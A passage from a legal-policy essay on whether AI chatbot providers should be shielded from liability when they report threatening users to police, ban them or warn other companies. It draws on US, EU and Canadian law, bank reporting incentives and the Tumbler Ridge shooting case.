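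Courts may read that defense more narrowly than its text suggests. In *Sams v. Yahoo* (2013), the Ninth Circuit considered both whether a subpoena appeared valid and what Yahoo actually knew. A judge who treated emergencies the same way would consider whether Martin's messages appeared to show one. The provider's delay could also count against it. If the reviewer read the messages on Monday and the company called the police the following week, the company would struggle to show that it believed disclosure couldn't wait.

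The Act permits the call but doesn't require it, so a provider that ignores Martin's messages doesn't break this law. The exception covers only American authorities, because the Act defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local agency in the US. The FBI, which received OpenAI's report in the Florida case, fits that definition. A provider that wanted to send a Canadian user's messages to Canadian police would have to go through an American agency or find another exception, such as the user's consent.

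### Whether the Act covers chatbots at all

The Act protects messages held by an "electronic communication service", which lets people send and receive messages, or a "remote computing service", which offers storage or processing to the public. Congress wrote it for email and rented computer time, and it's unclear whether it covers a conversation with a chatbot.

A chatbot company looks a lot like a remote computing service, because it receives text from a customer, processes it and stores the result. The Act also protects material "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer sent, a phrase from 1986 that describes a chatbot's answer fairly well.

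But the same provision applies only if the company holds the material solely to provide storage or processing and has no authority to access the contents for any other service. Many AI companies' terms let them train models on users' conversations, and a court could decide that this takes them outside the category. The argument that chatbots are electronic communication services has a different weakness, because Martin wasn't writing to another person. The Act allows disclosure with the recipient's consent, so if the company itself was the intended recipient, it could consent.

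A provider that persuades a court that the Act doesn't apply to chatbots may lose its best defense. If the Act covers Martin's chats, he has a federal right to keep them from the police outside the listed exceptions, but a provider that relies on the emergency exception has a defense against nearly every kind of claim. If the Act doesn't cover them, Martin loses his federal claim, but the provider would find it harder to argue that it relied on a statutory authorization when he sues under state law for defamation or invasion of privacy.

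### Child abuse material: a duty with an immunity

The main US reporting duty for online services concerns child sexual abuse. Under the statute in PolicyRisk's *§2258A Reporting Requirements of Providers*, a provider must report an "apparent violation" of certain laws as soon as reasonably possible after it gains actual knowledge of the facts. These laws cover child abuse images and, since 2024, child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors. Reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. If the facts indicate only that an offense involving abuse images is planned or imminent, the provider may report it but doesn't have to.

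A large provider that knowingly and willfully fails to make a required report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for the first failure and $1 million for each later one. Before 2024, the maximums were $150,000 and $300,000. The statute doesn't require providers to look for such material, and a duty to scan would raise problems under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches.

In return, Congress gave providers immunity. PolicyRisk's *§2258B Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling* reproduces the text, which bars civil claims and criminal charges "arising from the performance of the reporting or preservation responsibilities" of a provider. The exceptions cover intentional misconduct, actual malice, reckless disregard of a substantial risk of physical injury, and acting for an unrelated purpose, but not carelessness. A provider would therefore normally keep its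 immunity if it hastily reported an innocent parent's bath-time photo, but it risks the fine if it knowingly ignores a real abuse image.

### The man whose pictures showed adults

A Florida case tested how far this immunity extends. According to Pfefferkorn, William Lawshe kept legal adult pornography in Verizon's cloud storage, run by a vendor called Synchronoss. Software matched two of his images to a list of digital fingerprints. NCMEC had tagged one entry as "apparent" abuse material and the other as "unconfirmed". Synchronoss reported both automatically. In its report on the "unconfirmed" image, it stated that it had viewed the whole file and that the file showed a prepubescent child. Lawshe says this was false and that anyone could see both pictures showed adults. Police arrested him based on that report, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

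Lawshe sued Verizon and Synchronoss for defamation and for violating the Stored Communications Act. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed the claims over the "apparent" image but let the claims over the "unconfirmed" one proceed. The judge reasoned that an "unconfirmed" tag didn't give the companies knowledge of an apparent violation, so they had no duty to report that image and therefore no immunity for reporting it. The alleged lie about having viewed the file could also amount to actual malice. The companies also raised the good-faith defense, but the judge wouldn't consider it yet because the facts supporting it weren't in Lawshe's complaint.

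The parties settled in January 2026, and at their request the court vacated the ruling on February 2. The ruling still shows a weakness in tying immunity to a duty to report, since a company that cautiously reports something just short of the legal trigger may lose its protection. The same reasoning could deny immunity for reports of planned abuse, which the statute allows but doesn't require. A court would have to decide whether an optional report is one of a provider's "responsibilities".

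Pfefferkorn welcomed the vacatur. She accepts that baseless reports can ruin users' lives at no expense to providers. But she objects to the judge's distinction between mistaken reports, which keep their immunity, and "unfounded" ones, which lose it. She thinks plaintiffs would mostly respond by calling reports "unfounded" in their complaints. Human review of every flagged image would also be slow, expensive and traumatic for the reviewers. If reporting became risky, companies could stop scanning, since the law doesn't require it. She found only two earlier lawsuits that involved the immunity, both unsuccessful.

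Her point about scale is persuasive for image matching but much less so for violent threats. Online services sent the CyberTipline nearly 36 million reports in 2023, while OpenAI made about 200 police referrals in a recent quarter. A company can have someone read the whole conversation before each of 200 referrals. Reading Martin's messages also doesn't involve the same harm as looking at abuse images all day.

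### What banks get for reporting customers

Banks have the strongest protection of any reporter in the table. Under Treasury rules, a bank must file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank normally has 30 days to file and must not tell the customer about the report.

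Section 5318(g)(3) protects a bank that discloses a "possible violation" of law from liability to any person for the disclosure under federal law, state law or a contract. It covers voluntary reports as well as required ones, so banks don't face the problem that Verizon had with the "unconfirmed" image. The section doesn't mention good faith, so in *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999) the federal appeals court in New York held that even a bank accused of lying in its report was immune. Two years earlier, in *Lopez v. First Union*, the Eleventh Circuit had required a good-faith suspicion for immunity.

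A bank can face very large penalties for failing to report, but no comparable penalty for filing too many reports. In October 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its controls against money laundering, which included failures to report suspicious transactions.

### Crying wolf

The economist Előd Takáts modeled what happens under such rules in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund. In his model, a bank monitors transactions and reports suspicious ones, and the government uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. If the bank fails to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, it pays a fine. A moderate fine makes the bank monitor carefully, but a very large one makes it report transactions that it barely suspects, until the reports are of little use to the government.

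A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose it costs a bank $500 to file a report and the expected fine for missing a crime is $50,000. Let p be the probability that a particular transaction is criminal. The bank saves money by filing whenever

p × $50,000 > $500,

which means whenever p is above 1%. If the expected fine rises to $5 million, the threshold falls to 0.01%, so the bank files even when the odds are 9,999 to 1 that the customer is innocent. It also has little reason to investigate first, since it will probably file whatever it finds.

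Immunity removes a cost that would otherwise discourage reporting. Suppose reporting an innocent customer exposed the bank to $500 in expected damages. With the original $50,000 fine, the bank would then file only when p × $50,000 exceeded $500 + (1 − p) × $500, which raises the threshold from 1% to about 2%. With the $5 million fine, the threshold would still be only about 0.02%, so the damages would make almost no practical difference. Legislatures that want fewer bad reports may therefore achieve more by lowering the penalty for failing to report than by letting reported people sue. Takáts recommended lower fines and a fee for each report.

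For AI providers, lawsuits over a failure to act would work like the fine in this model. Immunity for referrals would do little harm without such lawsuits, but if victims could also win large verdicts, providers would be in roughly the same position as banks.

### More reports, and what the police can do with them

Bank reporting has grown about as the model predicts. US banks filed roughly 81,000 suspicious activity reports in 1997, while financial institutions of all kinds filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Part of the increase comes from rules that extended the duty to other businesses, such as casinos and brokers. Electronic monitoring has also improved, so the totals alone can't show how much of the growth comes from defensive filing.

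There is less evidence about the quality of the reports. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group that was lobbying for lighter rules, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on about 4% of its reports. Investigators can search the database years later without telling the bank, so a lack of follow-up doesn't show that a report was useless. But the figure is low enough to suggest that banks write many reports that few people ever need.

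The evidence on child abuse reports is more troubling because mistakes can lead to arrests. In a 2024 study, Pfefferkorn and her Stanford colleagues found that police officers struggled to identify the urgent cases among the large number of tips, many of which lacked basic information. She attributes some of the volume to the law, since providers could report doubtful material without fear of liability to the user and leave NCMEC and the police to sort it out. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 206,000 reports through NCMEC in 2024 and found that roughly 48% described nothing criminal under German law. Some of those may have involved material that is illegal in the US, so they were not necessarily all errors, but German officers still had to process them.

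The total number of reports can mislead whether it rises or falls. CyberTipline reports fell from about 36 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. NCMEC explained that companies could now bundle many reports about one viral image into a single report, and that counting incidents separately would give 29.2 million. Encryption had also reduced what companies could see. The drop therefore doesn't mean that companies had become more careful or that abuse had declined.

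Amazon gave a recent example of defensive reporting when it filed hundreds of thousands of AI-related reports in the first half of 2025. According to Pfefferkorn, Bloomberg found in January 2026 that the reports came from Amazon's checks on its own training data. None concerned AI-generated images, and many of the files weren't abuse material. An Amazon spokesperson said the company believed it had "over-reported these cases to NCMEC to avoid accidentally missing something". No user appears to have suffered for these mistakes, but they misled the public by making it look as if AI-generated abuse images had surged.

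These systems handle millions of reports and rely heavily on software, so their error rates don't apply to a few hundred police referrals that people have reviewed. The systems do show how companies behave when they are penalized for failing to report but not for reporting by mistake.

### Sharing clues about hackers

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shows that a legislature can protect reporters without forcing them to report. A company may share "cyber threat indicators", such as malicious code or the addresses of servers used in an attack, with the government or with other companies. Before sharing, it must remove any personal information that it knows to be unrelated to the threat. If the company follows the Act's rules, courts must promptly dismiss suits over the sharing. The Act creates no duty to share, or to warn or act on what a company receives.

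The Act is also the only law in the table whose immunity clearly covers warnings from one company to another. If an AI provider caught someone using its model to write malware, the immunity would let it send the code's fingerprint to its competitors. It wouldn't cover sending them Martin's name, because he is threatening a person and the Act concerns threats to computer systems. Nobody knows how many of these warnings companies would have shared without the immunity, so it's hard to say how much it achieves.

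The cyber information-sharing law has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A stopgap funding bill then extended it to December 11, 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. In early December, companies still had the law's protection but could count on it for only a few more days. Companies remain protected after the law expires for sharing they did while it was in force.

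Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 as part of the annual defense bill, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A company deciding whether to build a permanent system for sharing warnings has to consider that its legal protection could lapse during the next budget dispute.

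### Duties in Canada and the European Union

Canada's law on child abuse material is milder than the American one. Under the 2011 act, an internet service that learns of a web address where such material may be publicly available must report it to a designated organization. If the company has reasonable grounds to believe that someone used its service to commit an offense, it must notify the police. Nobody can sue over a report made in good faith, and the company doesn't have to search for material. As Parliament passed it, the act set a maximum fine of C$10,000 for a company's first violation, which gives companies far less reason to report defensively than the American penalties do.

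Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act is much closer to Martin's case. It applies when a hosting service becomes aware of information "giving rise to a suspicion" that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has taken place, is taking place or is likely to take place. The service must promptly inform the authorities of the country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. Even small companies must comply, and a company that doesn't can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

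If a chatbot provider counts as a hosting service, Article 18 would cover more cases than OpenAI's own test of an "imminent and credible" risk, because it requires only a suspicion that a serious crime is likely and doesn't require the crime to be imminent. If Martin lived in Lyon, a reviewer who suspected that he meant what he wrote would probably have to tell the French authorities, even if the reviewer doubted that he would act soon.

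Article 18 gives companies no immunity for their reports. A legal duty to report gives a company grounds under EU data protection law to hand over personal data, so Martin would have trouble suing over a disclosure that the article required. But if the suspicion was careless, the company would have to defend itself under the ordinary law of the country where he sued. This uncertain risk gives companies some reason to check a suspicion before reporting it, but a fine of 6% of turnover for failing to report will usually outweigh the risk of a suit by one user.

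### What Bill C-34 would require of chatbots

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media, chatbots and some other services. It defines a chatbot service partly by its ability to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Regulations would set the number of users above which a service is covered, and the government could also designate smaller services that pose a significant risk.

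Section 51 requires a chatbot to "immediately interrupt its interaction with the user" if the user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person. The chatbot must also direct the user to a suitable crisis service where they can talk to a human at that moment. Martin would see a phone number or a chat link, but the section doesn't require the company to close his account or tell anyone about him.

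A novelist who writes a killer's monologue isn't expressing an intention to kill, so the section doesn't require the chatbot to interrupt. But software has to detect the difference, and the bill sets no standard for accuracy. Under section 32, social media companies' duty to reduce harmful content doesn't require measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression". The sections on chatbots contain no such limit. A user whom the chatbot interrupts by mistake could complain to a "resource person" at the company but would have no right to a formal reconsideration, which social media users get for certain removed content.

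Section 17 of the bill orders the Commission to issue guidelines on when a service "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), what it should tell them and how, but the bill imposes no duty to notify the police. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This is a low bar because it requires only suspicion of a risk. The Commission would first have to consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner, and if it rejected a recommendation, it would have to explain why to the Privacy Commissioner.

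Section 58 requires each chatbot company to submit a digital safety plan that describes the criteria and processes, "if any", that it uses to decide whether to notify the police. A company could lawfully state that it has none. A company that has made referrals must report how many it made, to which police agencies and in what circumstances. The public version would omit the circumstances and any other details of the referrals that might prejudice an investigation. Canadians would still learn more about referrals than OpenAI now publishes, but they would not learn how many were justified.

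Regulations could later add a duty to notify. Section 52 lets the Commission prescribe further measures for "situations in which" a user expresses an intention to kill or injure, and that wording would cover a call to the police. The rest of the bill weighs against this reading. Parliament would have little need for section 17's guidelines if the Commission could order referrals. Section 128 also requires a review within three years that must recommend whether to impose a duty to notify, so the drafters apparently considered the question open.

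The bill also gives companies no immunity from civil suits when they interrupt a user or call the police. Its part on "Protections" mainly covers the Commission's staff and confidential information. A company can avoid a regulatory penalty by proving that it exercised due diligence, but this defense doesn't apply to a suit by Martin or his supervisor. A company that fails to build the interruption system would be subject to penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but ignoring the guidelines on calling the police would not alone break the law.

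The guidelines could still matter in court. If a provider disregarded them and Martin then attacked his supervisor, the supervisor's lawyer would surely cite them as evidence of what a careful company does. If Martin instead sued over a mistaken report, a provider that had followed the guidelines could cite them in its defense. Neither argument would be conclusive, because the bill doesn't say what effect the guidelines have in civil cases. Companies could therefore face pressure to report without getting the protection that usually comes with a duty to report.

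The bill is before the House of Commons heritage committee, where the responsible minister, Marc Miller, testified on December 1, 2026. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), one day of public testimony remained as of December 5, and the committee will consider amendments in the new year. Miller says he is open to changes, and the government has the majority to decide which ones pass. The main disputes so far are over a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hateful content.

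The law professor Michael Geist supports the bill's general approach but told the committee that it leaves too much undecided (Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*). He counted 50 key decisions that the bill puts off, 19 for the cabinet and 31 for the Commission, which doesn't exist yet. The guidelines on when to call the police would also have to wait for the Commission.

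## The case for a new shield

In the US, a provider that calls the police about Martin has to rely on the emergency exception, and it may lose even that if courts decide the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover chatbots. Several policy groups, companies and trade associations want better protection.

The broadest request comes from a paper by someone who had worked on counterterrorism at Meta. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published it while the Supreme Court was considering two cases about terrorist content online. The paper says regulators should "protect good faith disclosures to law enforcement from liability" and clarify when platforms may volunteer users' data, but that the protection should not encourage excessive referrals.

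Most of the others want a narrower shield that would protect AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Just Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all suggested that antitrust concerns get in the way. The article supports a Senate bill that its authors helped develop. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, also supports the bill, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market advocacy group, has asked the antitrust agencies for guidance.

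None of these requests is for a general safe harbor for protective actions. The case for one has to draw on arguments that different people have made for different purposes, and some of them would probably oppose such a safe harbor.

### Looking for misuse creates knowledge

The first argument runs as follows:

1. A provider that looks for misuse learns which of its users may be dangerous.
2. Once it knows about a dangerous user, a victim has a better chance of holding it liable for what that user does.
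3. A provider that doesn't look avoids this liability.
4. Therefore, unless the law protects providers that look, some will prefer not to.

*Stratton Oakmont* gave online services a reason not to screen posts for libel. The Gavalas suit against Google shows how AI providers can have a similar reason not to check conversations. If Google had never checked them, the plaintiff's lawyers would have had no flags to cite.

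Brookings extends the argument to referrals. The paper says that companies often discover real-world dangers first, and may stop investigating and reporting them if doing so exposes them to liability. A referral is evidence that the company was carrying dangerous material and knew it. If the police did nothing about Martin and he then attacked his supervisor, the supervisor's lawyer could use the referral to prove what the provider knew and when.

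Automated detection makes it harder to say what a company knows. One question in the paper is whether a platform "knows" that a post is hateful when its classifier gives a probability of 80%, or 50%. Suppose a classifier gives Martin's messages a 60% chance of being a real threat. If a court would treat that score as knowledge, the provider must either have someone review every message that scores 60% or stop producing the scores.

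The Supreme Court has since weakened the second premise a little. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), it held that a platform doesn't aid a terrorist attack merely because it knows terrorists use its service and fails to remove them. But that case concerned a federal terrorism statute and a general awareness of misuse, while a reviewer who has read Martin's messages has much more specific knowledge.

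The third premise is weaker. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, agrees that an overly broad duty to warn could lead companies to avoid monitoring entirely. But she expects courts would reject willful blindness, given clear evidence that serious harm is already occurring. She therefore favors a narrow duty to protect or warn.

Courts might have trouble recognizing willful blindness, though. A company that deletes chats within an hour can say it does so to protect users' privacy, and this may well be true. A judge would struggle to tell whether the company also wanted to avoid finding out about people like Martin.

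So far, liability hasn't led the largest companies to stop looking for misuse. OpenAI strengthened its commitment to call the police after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, even though its earlier review of the attacker's account had drawn so much criticism. Public pressure probably mattered more to OpenAI than the legal advantage of not knowing about misuse, but a small, little-known company might choose differently.

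The argument also doesn't fully support its conclusion, because the liability that comes from knowledge is mostly to victims, and a shield against wrongful-action claims wouldn't remove it. If a reviewer reads Martin's messages and wrongly decides that he is harmless, the supervisor can still sue. To solve this problem, a legislature would have to protect the monitoring itself, for example by limiting how victims can use flags and referrals as evidence. That would weaken victims' legal position, which a shield against claims by banned users need not do.

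### The cheaper mistake

In a doubtful case, a provider can make the mistake of acting against someone harmless or of leaving someone dangerous alone. The second argument assumes that the provider will choose the mistake that costs it less, and that this won't always be the one that does less harm. It concludes that the law should change the provider's costs.

Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* applies this reasoning to a California law that may make a provider liable if someone later links a conversation to harm. It predicts that chatbots will respond to any hint of distress by repeating a crisis-line number or ending the conversation. Either response protects the company but may leave a person who wanted to talk worse off.

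The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, similarly warns in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that a legal duty to report to the police could produce many referrals based on ambiguous signals. Companies usually lack the context to interpret what they read. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the police knew about the attacker's mental health crises and the guns in the home, while OpenAI had only the chats.

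Both examples are good evidence that companies respond to liability, but they are weak support for a shield. In each, a company does too much because it fears being sued for doing too little. Protecting it from lawsuits by the people it wrongly acts against would push it to do even more.

The argument supports a shield only if acting is legally risky and doing nothing is not. Account closures don't meet that condition, because banned users who sue in the US nearly always lose. Referrals to the police come closer. Martin could bring a plausible defamation or privacy claim over a mistaken report, whereas his supervisor would struggle to show that the provider owed him any duty to make one. A company that thought only about lawsuits would therefore not report, and a shield would remove that reason for staying silent.

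But if courts start to recognize a duty to warn, providers could also be liable for staying silent, and immunity would then encourage them to report defensively, as banks do. The case for a shield is therefore strongest while victims' claims remain weak, although providers will want one most when victims start winning.

One way around this is to judge a company by its procedures. A report from New York University's Center on Tech Policy, summarized by the Social Science Research Council, would require chatbot providers to publish and follow a policy on escalating threats of violence. Their accountability would depend on whether they carry it out in good faith. Under such a rule, a careful reviewer who misjudged Martin in either direction would cause the company less trouble than a careless one who happened to be right.

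### No time to ask a lawyer

The third argument is that a company needs to know before an emergency that the law will protect it. Some threats leave only hours to act. Lawyers need longer than that when the law is unclear, and a cautious lawyer will often advise waiting.

Just Security describes this problem among security researchers. The law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let them contact their counterparts at other companies directly, and a formal opinion from the antitrust agencies often takes months. In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a post for a University of Minnesota law journal, Van Dort (2026) proposes that providers send serious threats of violence to a tipline, where experts would decide whether to involve the police. She says this would relieve providers of the potential liability for making that decision themselves.

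For a referral to American police, the argument is weaker than it sounds, because Congress wrote the emergency exception for exactly this situation. A company's lawyers can also do most of their work in advance by writing criteria for the reviewers, instead of studying each conversation from scratch.

OpenAI also had time to act in the Tumbler Ridge case. Its software flagged the attacker's posts by June 2025, and about a dozen employees reviewed them. The company debated what to do, banned the account and decided not to refer the case to police. The shooting took place the following February. According to Van Dort, OpenAI concluded that there was no credible and imminent threat. It also raised the danger of sending police to people who may not have broken any law, and neither of these reasons involves a fear of being sued.

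The argument is stronger across borders, because the emergency exception covers only American authorities. Canada's privacy law allows companies to disclose personal information to officials in an emergency, but it can't lift an American prohibition. If a user in Vancouver writes that he will kill someone tonight, going through an American agency could delay the response. Congress could fix this by extending the exception to the police of certain countries, which would be a much smaller change than a new immunity.

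### Warning the next company

The fourth argument concerns what happens after a ban:

1. A banned user can open an account with another provider within minutes.
2. The new provider won't know about the danger unless the old one shares a warning.
3. A provider that shares a warning risks claims for defamation, breach of privacy and antitrust violations.
4. Therefore providers keep quiet, and the user carries on elsewhere.

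The first two premises are true, but warnings would achieve less than those premises suggest. Martin could sign up under another name. He could also download an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computer, and then there would be no provider to warn. Warnings would mostly stop careless or impulsive users, although that may describe many people who type their plans into a chatbot.

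Of the three legal risks in the third premise, defamation is the most manageable. In most US states, a person who shares a warning in good faith with someone who has a legitimate interest in it has a qualified privilege, the same rule that lets a former employer give an honest reference. The privilege fails if the sender knew the warning was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Wording also matters, because "We closed this account after messages about a former supervisor" is much easier to defend than "this man is dangerous".

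If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it lets a provider give another company Martin's name and email address, but generally not his messages, because the emergency exception covers only disclosures to government. The second company would learn that the provider considers him a threat but could not check the claim. It could ignore the warning or ban him on the provider's word. European data protection law also restricts what private companies may do with information about suspected crimes.

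Under antitrust law, an agreement among competitors to shut out a customer can be an illegal boycott, and a plaintiff who wins can recover three times the loss. The risk is much lower if companies only exchange information and each decides for itself what to do. Martin would also have to show harm to competition, and excluding one bookkeeper hardly harms competition. A startup that every major provider had banned for copying their models would have a more serious claim.

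A bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), deals only with the antitrust risk and offers no protection from defamation or privacy claims. It would give companies a defense when they exchange information in good faith about listed dangers, such as biological weapons, serious threats to critical infrastructure and theft of models by China or Russia. The company would have to prove its good faith and that it had essentially no other purpose, and the protection for sharing information doesn't permit boycotts. A warning about someone trying to make nerve gas would probably qualify, but a warning about Martin would not, because a threat to one man isn't on the list.

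Lawfare's *Translating Tech Policy Experimentation Into Practice* makes the proposal closest to Martin's case. In a four-year trial, platforms would share personal information about users they had removed for terrorist content. The government would agree not to enforce privacy, consumer protection or antitrust law against the platforms for what they did in good faith. But that promise wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, so a user wrongly labeled a terrorist could still sue.

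Warnings about users have also become tied to a much more controversial request by AI companies for permission to agree to slow down development. The Senate bill covers some of these agreements as well as information sharing. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the companies' sincerity. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration has called their bid "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. In September 2026, a private lawsuit accused four AI companies of having already made an illegal agreement to slow down, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). A separate bill covering warnings about dangerous users might have an easier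 time in Congress.

### Has fear of a lawsuit stopped anyone?

All four arguments would be more convincing with an example of a provider that wanted to act but held back for fear of being sued. The closest example concerns distillation, in which a company trains a model on the answers of another company's model. American developers accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale through deceptive accounts. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns, according to Just Security.

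This is direct testimony that fear of legal liability prevented cooperation against misuse. But Meserole represents companies that have a commercial reason to want an exemption, since distillation threatens their profits. According to the article, competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. His testimony also concerns antitrust claims, which are a different risk from a user suing over a mistaken ban or police report.

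In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because lawyers had told them it might raise antitrust concerns. The agencies said publicly that these worries were largely unfounded, but Congress still passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act the following year. Companies can evidently hold back because of a mostly imaginary legal risk, which is a reason to clarify the law even where it already allows the conduct.

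None of this evidence shows that a provider left a dangerous account open, or decided not to report a threat to the police, because it feared a claim by the user. Brookings presents the effect on referrals as a prediction. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the best-documented decision not to report, OpenAI gave other reasons.

In comments on antitrust, the International Center for Law & Economics points out that the damage lies in collaborations that never occur. Likewise, the damage from fear of users' lawsuits would lie in referrals that are never made. A company is unlikely to announce that it ignored a threat on its lawyers' advice, and that advice is usually confidential. The lack of examples is therefore only weak evidence that this fear makes no difference. But a legislature that wants to remove people's right to sue should have more evidence than the possibility of hidden cases. It could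 start by requiring providers to record why they decided against a referral.

### Providers already act without one

The obvious objection is that providers already ban millions of accounts and make hundreds of police referrals without a special shield. Anthropic reported the Florida woman who wrote about a sheriff's office and a San Francisco user who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. If these companies feared wrongful-action claims, they would presumably ban and report fewer users.

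The reply is convincing for account closures in the US, but less so elsewhere. Brookings describes how Facebook removed the page of CasaPound, an Italian neo-fascist group, in 2019. An Italian court issued a preliminary order that Facebook restore the page and pay the group €800 for each day it stayed down. In Germany, Facebook suspended a far-right politician for 30 days after she replied to an insult by suggesting she might use weapons. A regional court held that the company's own rules weren't a sufficient reason to remove a comment that was legal under German hate speech law. These rulings show that banned users can win in court, though they may not help someone like Martin because they concern political speech on a public platform.

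The number of referrals is weaker evidence than the number of bans. It shows that fear of lawsuits hasn't stopped all reporting, but not how many threats companies decided not to report. The referrals also come from companies that can afford to defend a lawsuit. Legal fees could put a small provider out of business even if it won a defamation case.

The law also protects these actions unequally. Account closures have the strongest protection. Section 230 doesn't cover referrals and probably doesn't cover blocking an agent's purchase. If the provider stops Martin's agent from buying something, its contract with him may defeat any claim he brings, but it doesn't bind a seller who loses the sale.

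## The case for holding providers liable when they fail to act

Many people who have lost relatives to a chatbot user's violence want providers held liable for failing to act. A provider can read its users' messages and decide alone whether to tell anyone, and no court has yet made one pay damages for staying silent. These families argue that the prospect of damages would give providers a reason to alert someone. A safe harbor could remove that reason before any court had tested whether providers are liable.

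Supporters of provider liability want different things. The families and survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting want compensation, and so does the government of British Columbia, which is suing over its own costs. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI over how it marketed ChatGPT. Lior wants courts to recognize a narrow duty to protect people from dangerous users, and some advocacy groups want legislatures to impose a broader duty of care.

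These people would lose very little from a safe harbor that only stopped Martin from suing over his closed account. They have much more to fear from one that also stopped the supervisor he attacked from suing.

### Eight months before the shooting

Jesse Van Rootselaar was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Over several days in June 2025, she described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the messages, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some took the messages as a sign of real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). OpenAI closed the account, but its leaders decided not to call the police.

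OpenAI judged that her messages did not show the credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm that it required for a referral at the time. It also told the newspaper that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. At least 25 other people were injured. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. The company's system for catching banned users who return had missed her.

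OpenAI doesn't dispute the flag, the human review, the ban or its decision not to call the police. The account of employees urging their leaders to report her comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources.

### OpenAI's criteria before and after

Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She said that in June 2025 the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for referral. OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, as its April policy later described. She wrote that under the new criteria it would refer the account it had banned that June.

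O'Leary also promised direct points of contact with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which software flags a conversation. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town. He wrote that an apology was "necessary to recognize the harm and irreversible loss" it had suffered, according to Fortune (2026).

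O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which would put the work before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If the looser criteria were already in force by, say, December 2025, OpenAI could have applied them to the accounts it had recently banned for violence, and this account would have come up again before the attack. Solomon asked for a similar check in March. According to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, he wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year.

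The date could also matter in court. Federal evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using safety improvements to prove negligence, but only if the improvements were made after the injury. If OpenAI changed its criteria in the autumn of 2025, the families' lawyers could probably show a jury that the company had come to see its old test as too strict but still hadn't looked again at the people who had passed it.

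### What the families and the province allege

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco in April 2026. Thirty people who were present at the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on September 2. British Columbia and the local school board sued on September 21, and by November the court had 41 lawsuits over the shooting.

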